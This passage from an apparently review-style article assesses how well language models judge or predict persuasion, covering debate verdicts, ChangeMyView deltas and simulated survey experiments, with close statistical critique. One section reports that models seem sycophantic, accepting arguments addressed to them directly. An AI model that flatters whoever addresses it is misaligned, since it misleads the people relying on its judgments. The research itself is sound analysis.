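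A better test would tell the model the voter's initial position and ask whether the voter moved, and in which direction. It would also treat undecided voters separately. Longpre, Durmus and Cardie found in a 2019 study that the language features that predicted persuasion differed between undecided voters and those who switched sides. Facts about the voter were more useful for predicting which side won over undecided voters than for predicting who would switch.

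### Clear wins and close calls

GPT-4 did much better on debates from the same website in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024). It scored 86.22% and GPT-3.5 scored 82.04%, both in versions from November 2023. Two of the researchers judged 75 debates themselves and scored 77% and 79%.

The choice of debates probably explains most of the gap between 60% and 86%. Liu and colleagues kept only debates that one side won by more than two votes, which removed the close ones, where any judge does badly. They also did not allow "Tie" as an answer. Their models read the full text, whereas Rescala and colleagues removed rounds from the end of long debates to fit them into the memory of their smallest model. Their models therefore sometimes missed closing arguments that the voters had read. Those arguments affect who wins, or are at least correlated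 with winning. In the data Liu and colleagues used, a rule that always names the last speaker as the winner is right 67.53% of the time.

The claim that the models exceed human performance is less certain than the percentages make it seem. The human score of 79% comes from only 75 debates, so true human accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 88%. The models were scored on 1,500 debates, and their headline figures use the labels that gave each model its highest score. GPT-4 got 86.22% when the two sides were called "1" and "-1", but 79.72% when they were called "Pro" and "Con", the labels in the Rescala study. GPT-3.5 fell to 37.72%, which is worse than chance, when the prompt asked for the loser instead of the winner, even though the two questions are equivalent.

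This sensitivity suggests that the models respond to things other than the arguments. Liu and colleagues tested this on a balanced set of debates in which speaking last gave no advantage. GPT-3.5 still named "Pro" the winner in 61% of debates where Pro spoke last, but in only 33% where Con did. It also favoured whichever side the prompt listed second.

The position of an argument can mislead later models too. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) gave 12 open models, most of them from 2024, 13,952 pairs of short arguments. They asked which argument was better in logic, in rhetoric and in helping to settle a disagreement, and again allowed "Tie" as an answer. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama given three solved examples in its prompt, matched the human answer on 52.93% of pairs. Random guessing matched 35.83%, and always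 answering "A" matched about 47%, only about six points below the best model. That model did equally well on all three questions, including the one about rhetoric.

Ocampo and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate, based on a kappa of 0.493. But random guessing scores 0.286 on their version of kappa, instead of the roughly zero it would score on an ordinary kappa. People chose "A" about 47% of the time, "B" about 40% and "Tie" about 13%. If the model gave the answers in the same proportions, chance would produce 40% agreement, and the ordinary kappa would be about 0.2, on the border between "slight" and "fair".

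The models look better when their choices are used to rank the arguments. Ocampo and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each language model's choices, as in the PERSUASIO study, and compared the scores with those from human choices. The best Llama model's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the human scores, against 0.10 for always answering "A". The ranking also helps identify models that match people's choices by luck. Mistral-22B matched people on about 43% of pairs, but its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with theirs. It chose the second argument too often, and people also preferred the second argument fairly often.

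How much better anyone could do on these pairs is unknown, because only one crowdworker judged each of them.

### One reader or the whole crowd

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had enough human raters to address this. Their paper, *STATe-of-Thoughts*, introduces a way to steer a language model through different lines of argument, and uses GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to judge the results. To check the judge, they asked 288 Americans which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Each person saw ten of the 50 pairs, and ties were not allowed. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72.0% of the pairs, while two people who saw the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time. These figures are easy to misread because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between two individuals.

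It is tempting to conclude that the model beat people by 16 points. But the first figure compares the model with a majority of around 58 people, whose individual quirks have largely cancelled out, and the second compares one person with another, quirks included. If a share *p* of people prefer the first argument, and *p* is above one half, then

- one person agrees with the majority with probability *p*;
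- two people agree with each other with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

With *p* at 70%, the first figure is 70% and the second is 58%. The same people score 12 points lower only because they are compared with another person instead of the crowd.

The right comparison for GPT-5-mini's 72.0% is 65.2%, the average share of people who sided with the majority. The model's lead is about seven points, but with only 50 pairs, the margin of error on its score is roughly 12 points either way, so it may or may not have been better than a typical participant.

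Bamberger and colleagues rely more on another statistic, the share of cases in which the model did at least as well as a randomly chosen participant at matching everyone else, which was 84.1%. This too sounds more decisive than it is, because the model gets credit whenever it gives the same answer as the participant. A coin would score about 67%, since it would give the participant's answer half the time, and in about a third of the remaining cases the participant would be in the minority. GPT-5-mini clearly beat a coin, but the test covered only one topic, and the arguments all came from a single model and took the same side.

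It is less clear what the model was responding to. In the wider study, argument length alone explained about 48% of the variation in the model-assigned scores for the plastics arguments. Readers may also like longer arguments, so a judge that mostly rewards length could agree with them fairly often on this topic but fail where shorter arguments work better.

Another way to make the comparison fair is to put the model in one rater's place. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) did this with 631 debate speeches of about 600 words. Each had scores from 15 experienced raters, who judged it from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side. The researchers measured how well pairs of raters agreed, then replaced one rater in each pair with a model and measured again. Several of the 23 models agreed with the remaining rater as well as the replaced rater had, and Qwen2.5-72B,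 an open model from 2024, agreed slightly better.

This is probably the best evidence that a model can replace an individual judge of argument, though these speeches were easier to judge than most. Some were by expert human debaters and others by GPT-2, a 2019 model whose long texts tend to wander, so a judge could do well just by telling competent speeches from incompetent ones. Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, matched people's rankings of the speeches less closely than some older models did. The stronger models also tended to score weak speeches more harshly than people did. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human speeches about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. A researcher could use such a model to rank speeches but not to estimate how people would rate them.

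Even trained readers often disagree about which argument is more persuasive when all the arguments are competent. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments by recent models and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%, the same rate as among the members of the public who read about plastics. Both graduates and the language models that acted as judges ranked GPT-5.1's arguments first overall. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate did. One rated GPT-4o about level with two newer models, and the other ranked Gemini 3 Pro last.

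## Predicting whether a reply changes someone's mind

Onlookers judged persuasiveness in the earlier tests, but on ChangeMyView the person an argument is meant to persuade reports whether it changed their mind. Researchers can therefore check a model's prediction for each reply against that report. Models do poorly on this test, only partly because of the test's flaws.

### How the forum became a dataset

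Anyone who posts an opinion on the forum ChangeMyView must explain it in at least 500 characters, engage promptly with challengers and accept that they may be wrong. If a reply changes their view, they award it a delta and explain what changed. A bot then confirms the delta. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 for *Winning Arguments*, and most later work uses their collection.

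Deltas are rare. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) count 11,643 among the collection's 1,017,724 comments, or about one in 87. To avoid this imbalance, researchers usually build tests in which half of the replies succeeded. Tan and colleagues matched each successful challenger with an unsuccessful one who had answered the same post in similar words. The task is to identify the successful challenger in each pair, with 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing.

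Choosing the longer opening reply gave the right answer about 60% of the time. A logistic regression using the vocabulary overlap between each reply and the post reached 65.1%. The best single predictor of success was a difference between the reply's content words and the post's. When Tan and colleagues cut both replies in a pair to the same length, word count became useless, but the overlap measures worked about as well as before.

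### Eight models judge single replies

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues used this collection to test eight models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They kept only the deltas that posters gave directly to a challenger's first reply, so that each delta was for a single text rather than a long exchange. They paired each of these replies with a randomly chosen failed reply to the same post, which produced 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts.

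The models judged each of the 6,032 replies alone, giving a verdict and then a justification. Because the verdict comes first, this is direct prediction, at least for models that don't reason by default.

Cohen's kappa between the models and the posters ran from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. With balanced labels it is easy to turn these figures into accuracy. If a model calls a share *q* of the replies persuasive, chance agreement is 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which is 0.5 whatever *q* is. So

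κ = (accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × accuracy − 1

and the eight models were right about 54% to 59% of the time. The reported error rates, from 41.1% to 46.1%, give the same answer.

Models with almost the same accuracy failed in opposite ways, as these rates, worked out from the published errors, show.

| Model | Successful replies it accepted | Failed replies it accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
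| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 55.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 54.4% |

GLM-4.7 predicted that most replies would not change the person's mind, and Gemini predicted that most would. Neither could tell persuasive replies from unpersuasive ones very well. MiniMax's predictions looked balanced but were unstable, with the same verdict in all three repeated runs for only 58.5% of replies. The other seven models were much more consistent.

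The models also agreed with one another more than with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55. The models seem to share tendencies that the posters do not have, so a majority vote among the models would probably not improve predictions much.

### What sways posters and what sways models

To find these habits, Chen and colleagues measured nine features of the posts and replies and fitted two logistic regressions, one to the posters' deltas and one to the pooled verdicts of all eight models. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that higher values of a feature were associated with higher odds of success, with the other features held constant. Asterisks mark figures that are not statistically significant.

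| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Formatting such as bullet points | 1.06* | 1.05 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |

Posters and models both favored long replies with links. The clearest difference is that posters favored replies that introduced new vocabulary, while models favored replies that stayed close to the post's own words. This difference deserves some confidence because Tan and colleagues had found the same preference among posters using differently matched pairs, though from the same forum and years. The evidence for a difference over confident wording is weaker. The two odds ratios are close, and one being significant when the other isn't doesn't show that posters and models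 differ.

Chen and colleagues also report that long and rigidly worded posts were harder to overturn, for people and models alike. Their design cannot show this for people, because every post appears equally often with a successful reply and with a failed one, so post lengths are the same for successes and failures. Any effect of post length in the posters' regression (odds ratio 0.95) must come from its correlation with features of the replies. The models could reject both replies to a long post, so their figure of 0.83 may reflect a real tendency to reject replies to longer posts.

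The study's claims about emotion and credibility call for even more caution. GPT-5.1 labelled each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility (such as citing personal experience or an expert). Posters gave deltas to 41.7% of the replies that relied on emotion alone, while the models accepted 24.3% on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility.

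But only 1.0% of the replies, about 60, use emotion alone, so their success rate with the posters has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Only 0.2% use credibility alone, and their 30.8% success rate with the posters is what four deltas among 13 replies would give. Emotion alone also did worse with the posters than the 50% average for all replies in the test. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* rated pairs of replies from the same collection, and the reply with the stronger emotional appeal won 51.6% of the time, about what chance would give. These results give little evidence that emotion wins deltas.

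The evidence on credibility is slightly stronger. More than 900 replies, 15.2% of the total, combined all three appeals. The models accepted 65.9% of them, while posters rewarded 57.1%, a gap too large for a few unusual replies to explain. However, these replies also appeal to reason and emotion, and they may be longer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of credibility.

### Playing the poster and watching from outside

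All of the model results from Chen and colleagues so far come from prompts that told the model it had written the post, then asked whether the reply had changed its view. This measures how a model reacts when it plays a role. Only their second condition asks the model to predict someone else's reaction, by casting it as an "impartial external observer" who must predict whether the reply changed the poster's mind. The rest of the wording is nearly the same.

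As observers, all eight models predicted persuasion less often. They missed more of the successful replies but misjudged fewer of the failed ones as successful. Half of the replies in the test had succeeded, yet every model now predicted "not persuaded" more than half the time. Vision-language models often have the opposite bias and predict persuasion too often.

Gemini's acceptance rate changed the most. It accepted about 80% of all replies as the poster but only about 20% as an observer. Its accuracy barely changed, from 54.4% to 53.2%.

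Gemini's verdicts under the two prompts agreed on 41% of replies, which is close to the highest agreement possible. Because the share of replies it accepted fell from 80% to 20%, about 59% of the verdicts had to change (using the unrounded figures), and only the other 41% could stay the same. Almost every change was therefore from "persuaded" to "not persuaded". Gemini answered "persuaded" less often under the new prompt, but it was no better at telling which replies had changed someone's mind.

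Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is addressing it. The challenger addresses the model directly when it plays the poster, but not when it plays an observer. People usually show the reverse pattern, believing that others are more easily persuaded than they are.

The observers' caution may also be more reasonable than it looks. Very few comments on the real forum earn a delta, and nothing in the prompt indicates that half of the replies in this test did. Someone who knew the forum well and judged a reply in isolation would also say "not persuaded" nearly every time. A yes-or-no answer combines two abilities: estimating how often persuasion happens and identifying which replies are more likely to persuade. Gemini's results show that the first can change a lot while the second stays the same.

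### How much of the failure belongs to the test

Deltas miss small shifts of opinion, and outsiders cannot easily correct these omissions. *Changing Views* (2019) points out that it can be very difficult for them to tell whether someone has been persuaded. Some posters may also give deltas for concessions too small to meet the definition in the prompt, which requires a total change or a "substantial adjustment".

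The labels for failed replies are less reliable than those for successful ones. The Chen study counts a reply as a failure even if it started a conversation that changed the poster's mind three messages later, or if it made a good argument but arrived too late. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. A model given only the post and the reply has no information about when the reply arrived. Tan and colleagues tried to ensure that the poster had seen enough unsuccessful challenges before leaving the discussion, but Chen and colleagues describe no such check for the failed replies they drew at random.

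Even so, mislabelled failures can't account for most of the errors. GPT-5.5's apparent mistakes cover 41.1% of all replies, and failed replies make up 50%. If all of those mistakes were replies labelled as failures that had actually changed someone's mind, about 82% of the failures would have to be mislabelled, which is very hard to believe on a forum where deltas are so scarce.

A better explanation for the models' weak results is that they had no information about the poster beyond the post. Two people can write similar posts about tipping in restaurants, one because they worked as a waiter and the other because they dislike being asked for money, and different replies might persuade them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack the poster's values, background and discussion history. Searching old Reddit posts, as Park and colleagues proposed, is one way to get some of this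 information.

It is unclear how well people can make this prediction from the same text. In a pilot test by Tan and colleagues, people tried to tell from the writing in two posters' posts which poster would be open to persuasion, and did no better than guessing. In *Persuasive Influence Detection*, Hidey and McKeown also examined how well novices predict persuasion. They attribute the difficulty to the need to take into account world knowledge, the dialogue and chains of reasoning.

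Finally, judging replies one at a time is harder than choosing between two, but the estimated difference is a few percentage points, so the models would still be weak if they judged pairs. The estimate assumes that a model's underlying scores for successful and failed replies form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. When GPT-5.4 mini judged replies singly in *Interpretable Feature Discovery*, it accepted 37.9% of the successful ones and 30.6% of the failed ones, an accuracy of 53.6%. Under the bell curve assumption, these rates imply that it would choose correctly from a pair about 56% of the time, which is close to its actual score of 56.9%. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's 59% accuracy on single replies corresponds to 62% or 63% on pairs.

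Memorization does not seem to be inflating these scores. Telling GPT-5.4 mini that the text came from ChangeMyView should make a memorized outcome easier to retrieve, but doing so left its accuracy unchanged at 53.6%.

### Models as raters of features

Some researchers have the model rate each reply on qualities such as clarity or use of evidence, instead of asking it whether the reply will change someone's mind. They then train a simple program on real deltas to learn how much weight to give each quality.

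*Interpretable Feature Discovery* used language models to find the qualities to rate. GPT-5.4 mini compared 6,000 pairs of exchanges and described differences that bear on persuasion. GPT-5.4 grouped these descriptions, which left 29 features, and GPT-5.4 mini rated every reply on each one from 0 to 10. A logistic regression learned the features' weights from 400 pairs. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* instead used eight features from psychological experiments, including how interesting a reply would be if true and how likely people would be to share it. Three open models from 2023 and 2024 rated the replies, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, made the prediction. Both studies tested their programs on the pairs that Tan and colleagues had set aside.

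| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| *Interpretable Feature Discovery*: GPT-5.4 mini picks the winner | 56.9% |
| *Interpretable Feature Discovery*: reply length alone | 59.3% |
| *Interpretable Feature Discovery*: regression on 29 rated features | 62.6% |
| *Interpretable Feature Discovery*: features designed by Tan and colleagues | 63.8% |
| *A Hybrid Theory*: three open models pick the winner | 56.9–64.9% |
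| *A Hybrid Theory*: random forest on rated features | 72.6–82.7% |

In the first four rows, GPT-5.4 mini did no better than a program that counts words, but its ratings were more useful than its verdicts when a regression trained on real outcomes set the weight of each rating. The model can apparently identify relevant features of an argument but not judge how much they matter to posters. With 800 test pairs, each of these scores has a margin of error of about three points, so the order of the closest ones is uncertain.

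Concrete examples and carefully qualified claims were the best predictors of success. The reply with more of either won about 60% of the time. Nineteen of the 29 features were significantly associated with winning, all positively. Length may explain some of these associations, because a longer reply has room for more of almost everything.

The result in the last row does not fit the others on this forum. A gain of up to 26 points is surprisingly large for eight simple ratings, and the best result came from Gemma 2, the smallest of the three models and the worst at picking the winner directly. The order of the replies may have leaked the answer. Each model rated both replies in a single prompt, as "comment1" and "comment2", and the paper does not state whether the order was shuffled. If the successful reply usually came first, the random forest would learn to identify it from any consistent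 difference in how the model rated first comments. Rating each reply in a separate prompt would show whether this happened, and until someone does that, the 82.7% should not count as the state of the art.

### Forecasting a delta halfway through

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) cut discussions off at a random point and asked small and large versions of Llama 3.1 (2024) whether the poster would eventually give a delta. They had the models reason step by step and answer on a scale from 1 to 10, then converted the answers to probabilities, so the models didn't have to choose yes or no.

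They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The skill score measures improvement over a reference forecast, so a negative value means the model did worse than the reference.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
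| Llama 3.1 70B, raw | 0.312 | −0.350 | 0.555 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, rescaled | 0.238 | −0.030 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 0.282 | −0.222 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rescaled | 0.236 | −0.022 | 0.765 |

The raw forecasts from both versions were worse than answering 50% every time. Rescaling them with a small amount of data on real outcomes made them much better, but still slightly worse than the reference.

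The F1 scores of almost 0.78 probably mean very little, though they look much more impressive than the skill scores. The skill scores imply that the reference forecast had a Brier score of about 0.231. If the reference was the overall share of discussions that ended in a delta, that share was about 64% or 36%. At 64%, a program that predicted a delta every time would have an F1 of 0.78, the same as the rescaled 70B model.

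Freeborn and colleagues also used a model to label the replies for ten strategies and related these to whether a reply earned a delta. Conceding a point had the strongest positive association, with a coefficient of 0.86, followed by building rapport at 0.39. Changing the subject (−0.48) and challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) were negatively associated with a delta, and logic and evidence had a slight negative association (−0.16).

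The last result is hard to reconcile with the other studies of the forum, in which links and evidence were associated with success. Part of the reason may be that Freeborn and colleagues looked at discussions in progress. Conceding a point may help a challenger persuade the poster, or the challenger may be responding to a poster who has already begun to change their mind, and one cannot tell which from a correlation.

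## Predicting a message's average effect on a population

A campaign that shows everyone the same advertisement needs to know only the advertisement's average treatment effect, not whose minds it will change. Language models have predicted such averages far better than they predict individual deltas on ChangeMyView. However, their best scores come from comparing very different experiments, while a campaign usually has to choose between similar messages on one issue.

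### How a model forecasts an experiment

To simulate a randomized experiment, a researcher describes a person to the model, say a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, and asks how she would answer a survey question. The researcher does this for many profiles that together resemble the population, asking about each profile once with the message in the prompt and once without it. If simulated support for a policy averages 55 out of 100 with the message and 52 without it, the predicted effect is 3 points.

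Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, write the real and simulated effects as

τ_H = E[Y(1, H) − Y(0, H)]

τ_L = E[Y(1, L) − Y(0, L)]

where Y is a person's answer, 1 and 0 mean with and without the message, H and L mean human and language model, and E is the average over the sample. The forecast is good if τ_L is close to τ_H. It can go wrong because the simulated people do not resemble the population, or because the model reacts to the message differently from a real person with the same profile. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the reaction may be easier to get right than the sample, since the prompt contains the whole message but only some facts about each person.

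The subtraction makes the task easier in one way, because errors common to both conditions cancel. If the model overestimates everyone's support for the policy by 10 points in both conditions, the predicted effect can still be exactly right.

A researcher can also skip the simulated people, describe the study to the model and ask it to predict the size of the effect. Human experts make a similar direct forecast when asked to predict an experiment's result.

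### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known test of the simulation method is a study by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects in total. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate the participants' responses, and its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones.

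*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, put the correlation at 0.85 across 476 effects from 105,165 participants, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies. The archive changed before publication, so these figures don't apply to the *Nature* study.

Memorization probably doesn't explain the result, because in the published study the correlation was also high for the many experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also did well. This helps other researchers check the finding, since a company can change or retire a model like GPT-4 without notice.

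GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which average many people's guesses and so are harder to match than one person's. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that the model's and people's forecasts combined were more accurate than either alone. The model and the people must have made partly different mistakes. Bickley also notes that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

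GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, an error that a correlation does not show. If the exaggeration were always twofold, halving the predictions would correct it. A researcher who planned a trial using the raw predictions would recruit far too few people, because the sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. An effect half as large as expected needs four times as many participants.

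### Why a high correlation may not find the best message

Suppose a model predicts the average effects of nine messages, three on each of three issues. People have barely thought about the first issue and are easy to persuade, while almost everyone has a fixed opinion on the third.

| Issue | Real effects of messages A, B, C | Predicted effects of messages A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tax rule | 9, 10, 11 | 11, 10, 9 |
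| School funding | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Abortion | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |

Across all nine messages, the correlation between real and predicted effects is 0.91. Within each issue, however, the model ranks the messages in exactly the reverse order, so a campaign that relied on its predictions would run the least effective message every time. The correlation is high because about 95% of the variation in the real effects is between issues, and the model correctly predicts that messages about tax rules change people's views more than messages about abortion.

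A model can also get the direction of many effects right just by predicting that arguments for a policy raise support and arguments against it lower support. This can produce a high correlation if the archive contains both kinds of argument.

The *Nature* study's second archive, which covers 606 effects from 15 megastudies (about 40 each), comes closest to the campaign's problem. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually for the same goal, so differences between topics matter less. The correlations were lower than in the main archive, as one would expect if some of the main result came from telling easy topics from hard ones. They were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, and Bickley interprets the results to mean that GPT-4 could often tell more effective interventions from less effective ones.

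The significance of matching experts depends on how well the experts predict. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast the effects in one large experimental study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts. GPT-3.5's correlation was only 0.07, so the ability seems to have appeared between one generation of models and the next. Because the effects all came from one study, GPT-4 was not simply telling the topics of different studies apart, but the experts also found these effects easy to predict.

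Experts do much worse with political messages. Broockman and colleagues compared forecasts with the measured effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, in research with 23,167 participants. Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes the professionals as people working for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations. There were about eight messages per issue, which is close to the choice a campaign faces. A model only as good as these experts would therefore be of little use to anyone choosing between messages.

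Part of the difficulty is that it is often hard to rank messages reliably from experiments. Suppose one message really raises support for a candidate by 1.0 percentage point and another by 1.5, and researchers show each to 2,000 people. If voters are split roughly evenly and the researchers do not adjust for earlier opinions, the better message will appear better in only about 62% of such experiments. A forecaster who knew the true effects would therefore appear to be right only about 62% of the time. The campaign advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues analysed pose the same problem, because their average effects were small and each of the 146 experiments tested only about four of them.

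The most informative test would be to have a current model rank Broockman's messages within each issue, then compare its accuracy with the professionals' and with the highest accuracy this noise allows. A high correlation across all 172 messages would not show whether the model can rank messages within an issue, for the same reason as in the table.

### Beyond survey panels

Other researchers have tested models on experiments that are less like opinion polls. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) used GPT-4 as the participant in 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of their 618 main effects. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested their system on field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. It picked the correct outcome for 78% of 276 experiments but was less reliable on complex social issues. Picking an outcome is easier than forecasting its size, and a campaign needs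 to know the size to decide whether a message is worth its cost.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used a stricter test. Models directly forecast 3,068 effects from 39 papers, using the plans that economists had registered before running their studies. All of the results came out after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect every time, and also more accurate than predicting the average effect from other papers.

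The models in that test also gave a range for each effect, and the ranges contained the true value about as often as they were supposed to. The ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict, so a persuasion campaign could run real experiments only where the range was wide. But the study covers many kinds of economic interventions, so the same question about rankings applies to it as to the *Nature* study. Its 3,068 effects are also not fully independent, because each paper contributed about 79 on average.

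Zhu and colleagues used three foreign-policy experiments from 2022 to test whether the method still works when people discuss a question before deciding. In the first, participants chose how to respond to an epidemic described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. In the second, they judged whether a harmful military incident was deliberate. The third varied the stated source of a proposal. Some participants decided alone, some in groups of equals and some as advisers to a leader. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reproduced the pattern of results in all three experiments when participants decided alone, and the direction of the effect in five of the six group comparisons.

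Getting five out of six directions right is thin evidence, because random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The experiments test famous biases, and their results were public before OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Discussion did not significantly weaken the effects in the human experiments, so a model that had learned the individual results and ignored discussion should also have scored well. Zhu and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that simulations can help researchers decide which treatments to test on people. They also found that adding simulated responses to an unrepresentative human sample sometimes improved the estimated effect.

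### Right about the average, wrong about the person

It may seem odd that models can forecast a population's response when they are so poor at predicting one reader's. Suppose a message wins over 10 of 100 undecided voters and has no effect on the rest. A model correctly expects 10 people to be persuaded but has no idea which ones, so it picks 10 at random. On average, the results look like this:

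| | Model predicts "persuaded" | Model predicts "not persuaded" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Not persuaded | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The model correctly predicts an effect of 10 percentage points, but only because the nine people it wrongly counted as persuaded offset the nine it missed. Of the 10 people it predicted would be persuaded, only one was. Its accuracy on individuals is 82%, lower than the 90% it would get by answering "not persuaded" every time, and its Cohen's kappa is 0.

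The same thing happens with answers on a scale. If simulated answers typically miss the real ones by 25 points out of 100, but the misses are random, the average over 1,000 people will usually be off by less than one point.

A test that checks only averages will therefore not show whether a model understands individuals. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) observes that many evaluations of simulated samples compare the overall spread of answers to each question without pairing simulated people with real ones. To make that comparison, researchers build "digital twins", models given detailed information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that these twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are based on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse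 Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions in such twins.

Advertisers who want to send each voter a different message cannot rely on the *Nature* result. A simulation estimates an effect for every profile, because the model can answer as the same person with and without the message, but experiments can check only the average effect within a group, such as women over 60.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

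The reverse failure is also possible. Most people's opinions barely move after one message, so a model that infers everyone's existing opinion from their profile and ignores the message will produce realistic answers, but it will also predict that no message has any effect.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) looked for this problem in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Li and Ji gave each participant's profile to three small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from 2025, and asked them to predict that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. For comparison, they fitted two simple regressions to the human data. All scores are on a 0–100 scale.

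| | Average error on individual answers | Average error on treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting what each person would answer, but their errors in predicting the messages' effects were about twice as large. The regressions had the advantage of learning from participants' real answers. But an error of around 9 points is too large for choosing between messages whose effects differ by one or two points.

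Researchers who use simulations usually have no real treatment effect to check against, so they tend to check whether the simulated answers look realistic. Li and Ji show that this can lead them to choose a worse prompt. They chose between prompts using only the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. Giving the model examples of how similar people had answered produced the smallest errors in predicting individual answers for all three models, but it made the predicted treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine cases (three models and three outcomes). For environmental action, Claude's error in the predicted effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

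By contrast, a prompt that told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour reduced the error on effects in eight of nine cases, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. It did not consistently improve the individual answers, so a researcher who selected prompts for realism would have had no consistent reason to choose it.

Predicted effects were hardly more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic, with a correlation of 0.10 between the two kinds of error. Noise probably explains some of this, because the sample had only about 80 people for each combination of country and condition (62 countries, 11 interventions and a control group), too few to measure a small effect precisely. The comparison between prompts is therefore stronger evidence. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve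 human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about people. Li and Ji's results suggest that realistic answers are not a sufficient test.

Li and Ji also edited three of the interventions to see what the models were responding to. When they reversed the persuasive force of a message about the scientific consensus on climate change, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effect on belief fell by about 4.5 points, as it should if the model was responding to the argument. The predictions for action made less sense. Removing the persuasive force raised the predicted effect on action by 3.5 points, while reversing it lowered the effect by 1.3.

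The model seems to have guessed people's behaviour partly from their attitudes. Among the human participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants the correlation was 0.39, and the reasoning prompt raised it to 0.75, so the prompt that improved the forecasts of average effects made the simulated people less like real ones in this respect. The link may be unusually weak for this action, since the 317 studies in the review of message pretesting found that the same kinds of message usually worked better on both attitudes and behaviour. Where the link is weak, though, a health campaign that relied on such a model could easily choose an advertisement that makes smokers disapprove of smoking over one that gets them to quit.

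## Judging whether an image is persuasive

Tests with images usually measure how well vision-language models predict perceived persuasiveness. The models tested so far label as persuasive most of the images that people rate highly, but also about half of the images that people rate poorly. Whether that is a good result depends on the measure and on which images the researchers kept.

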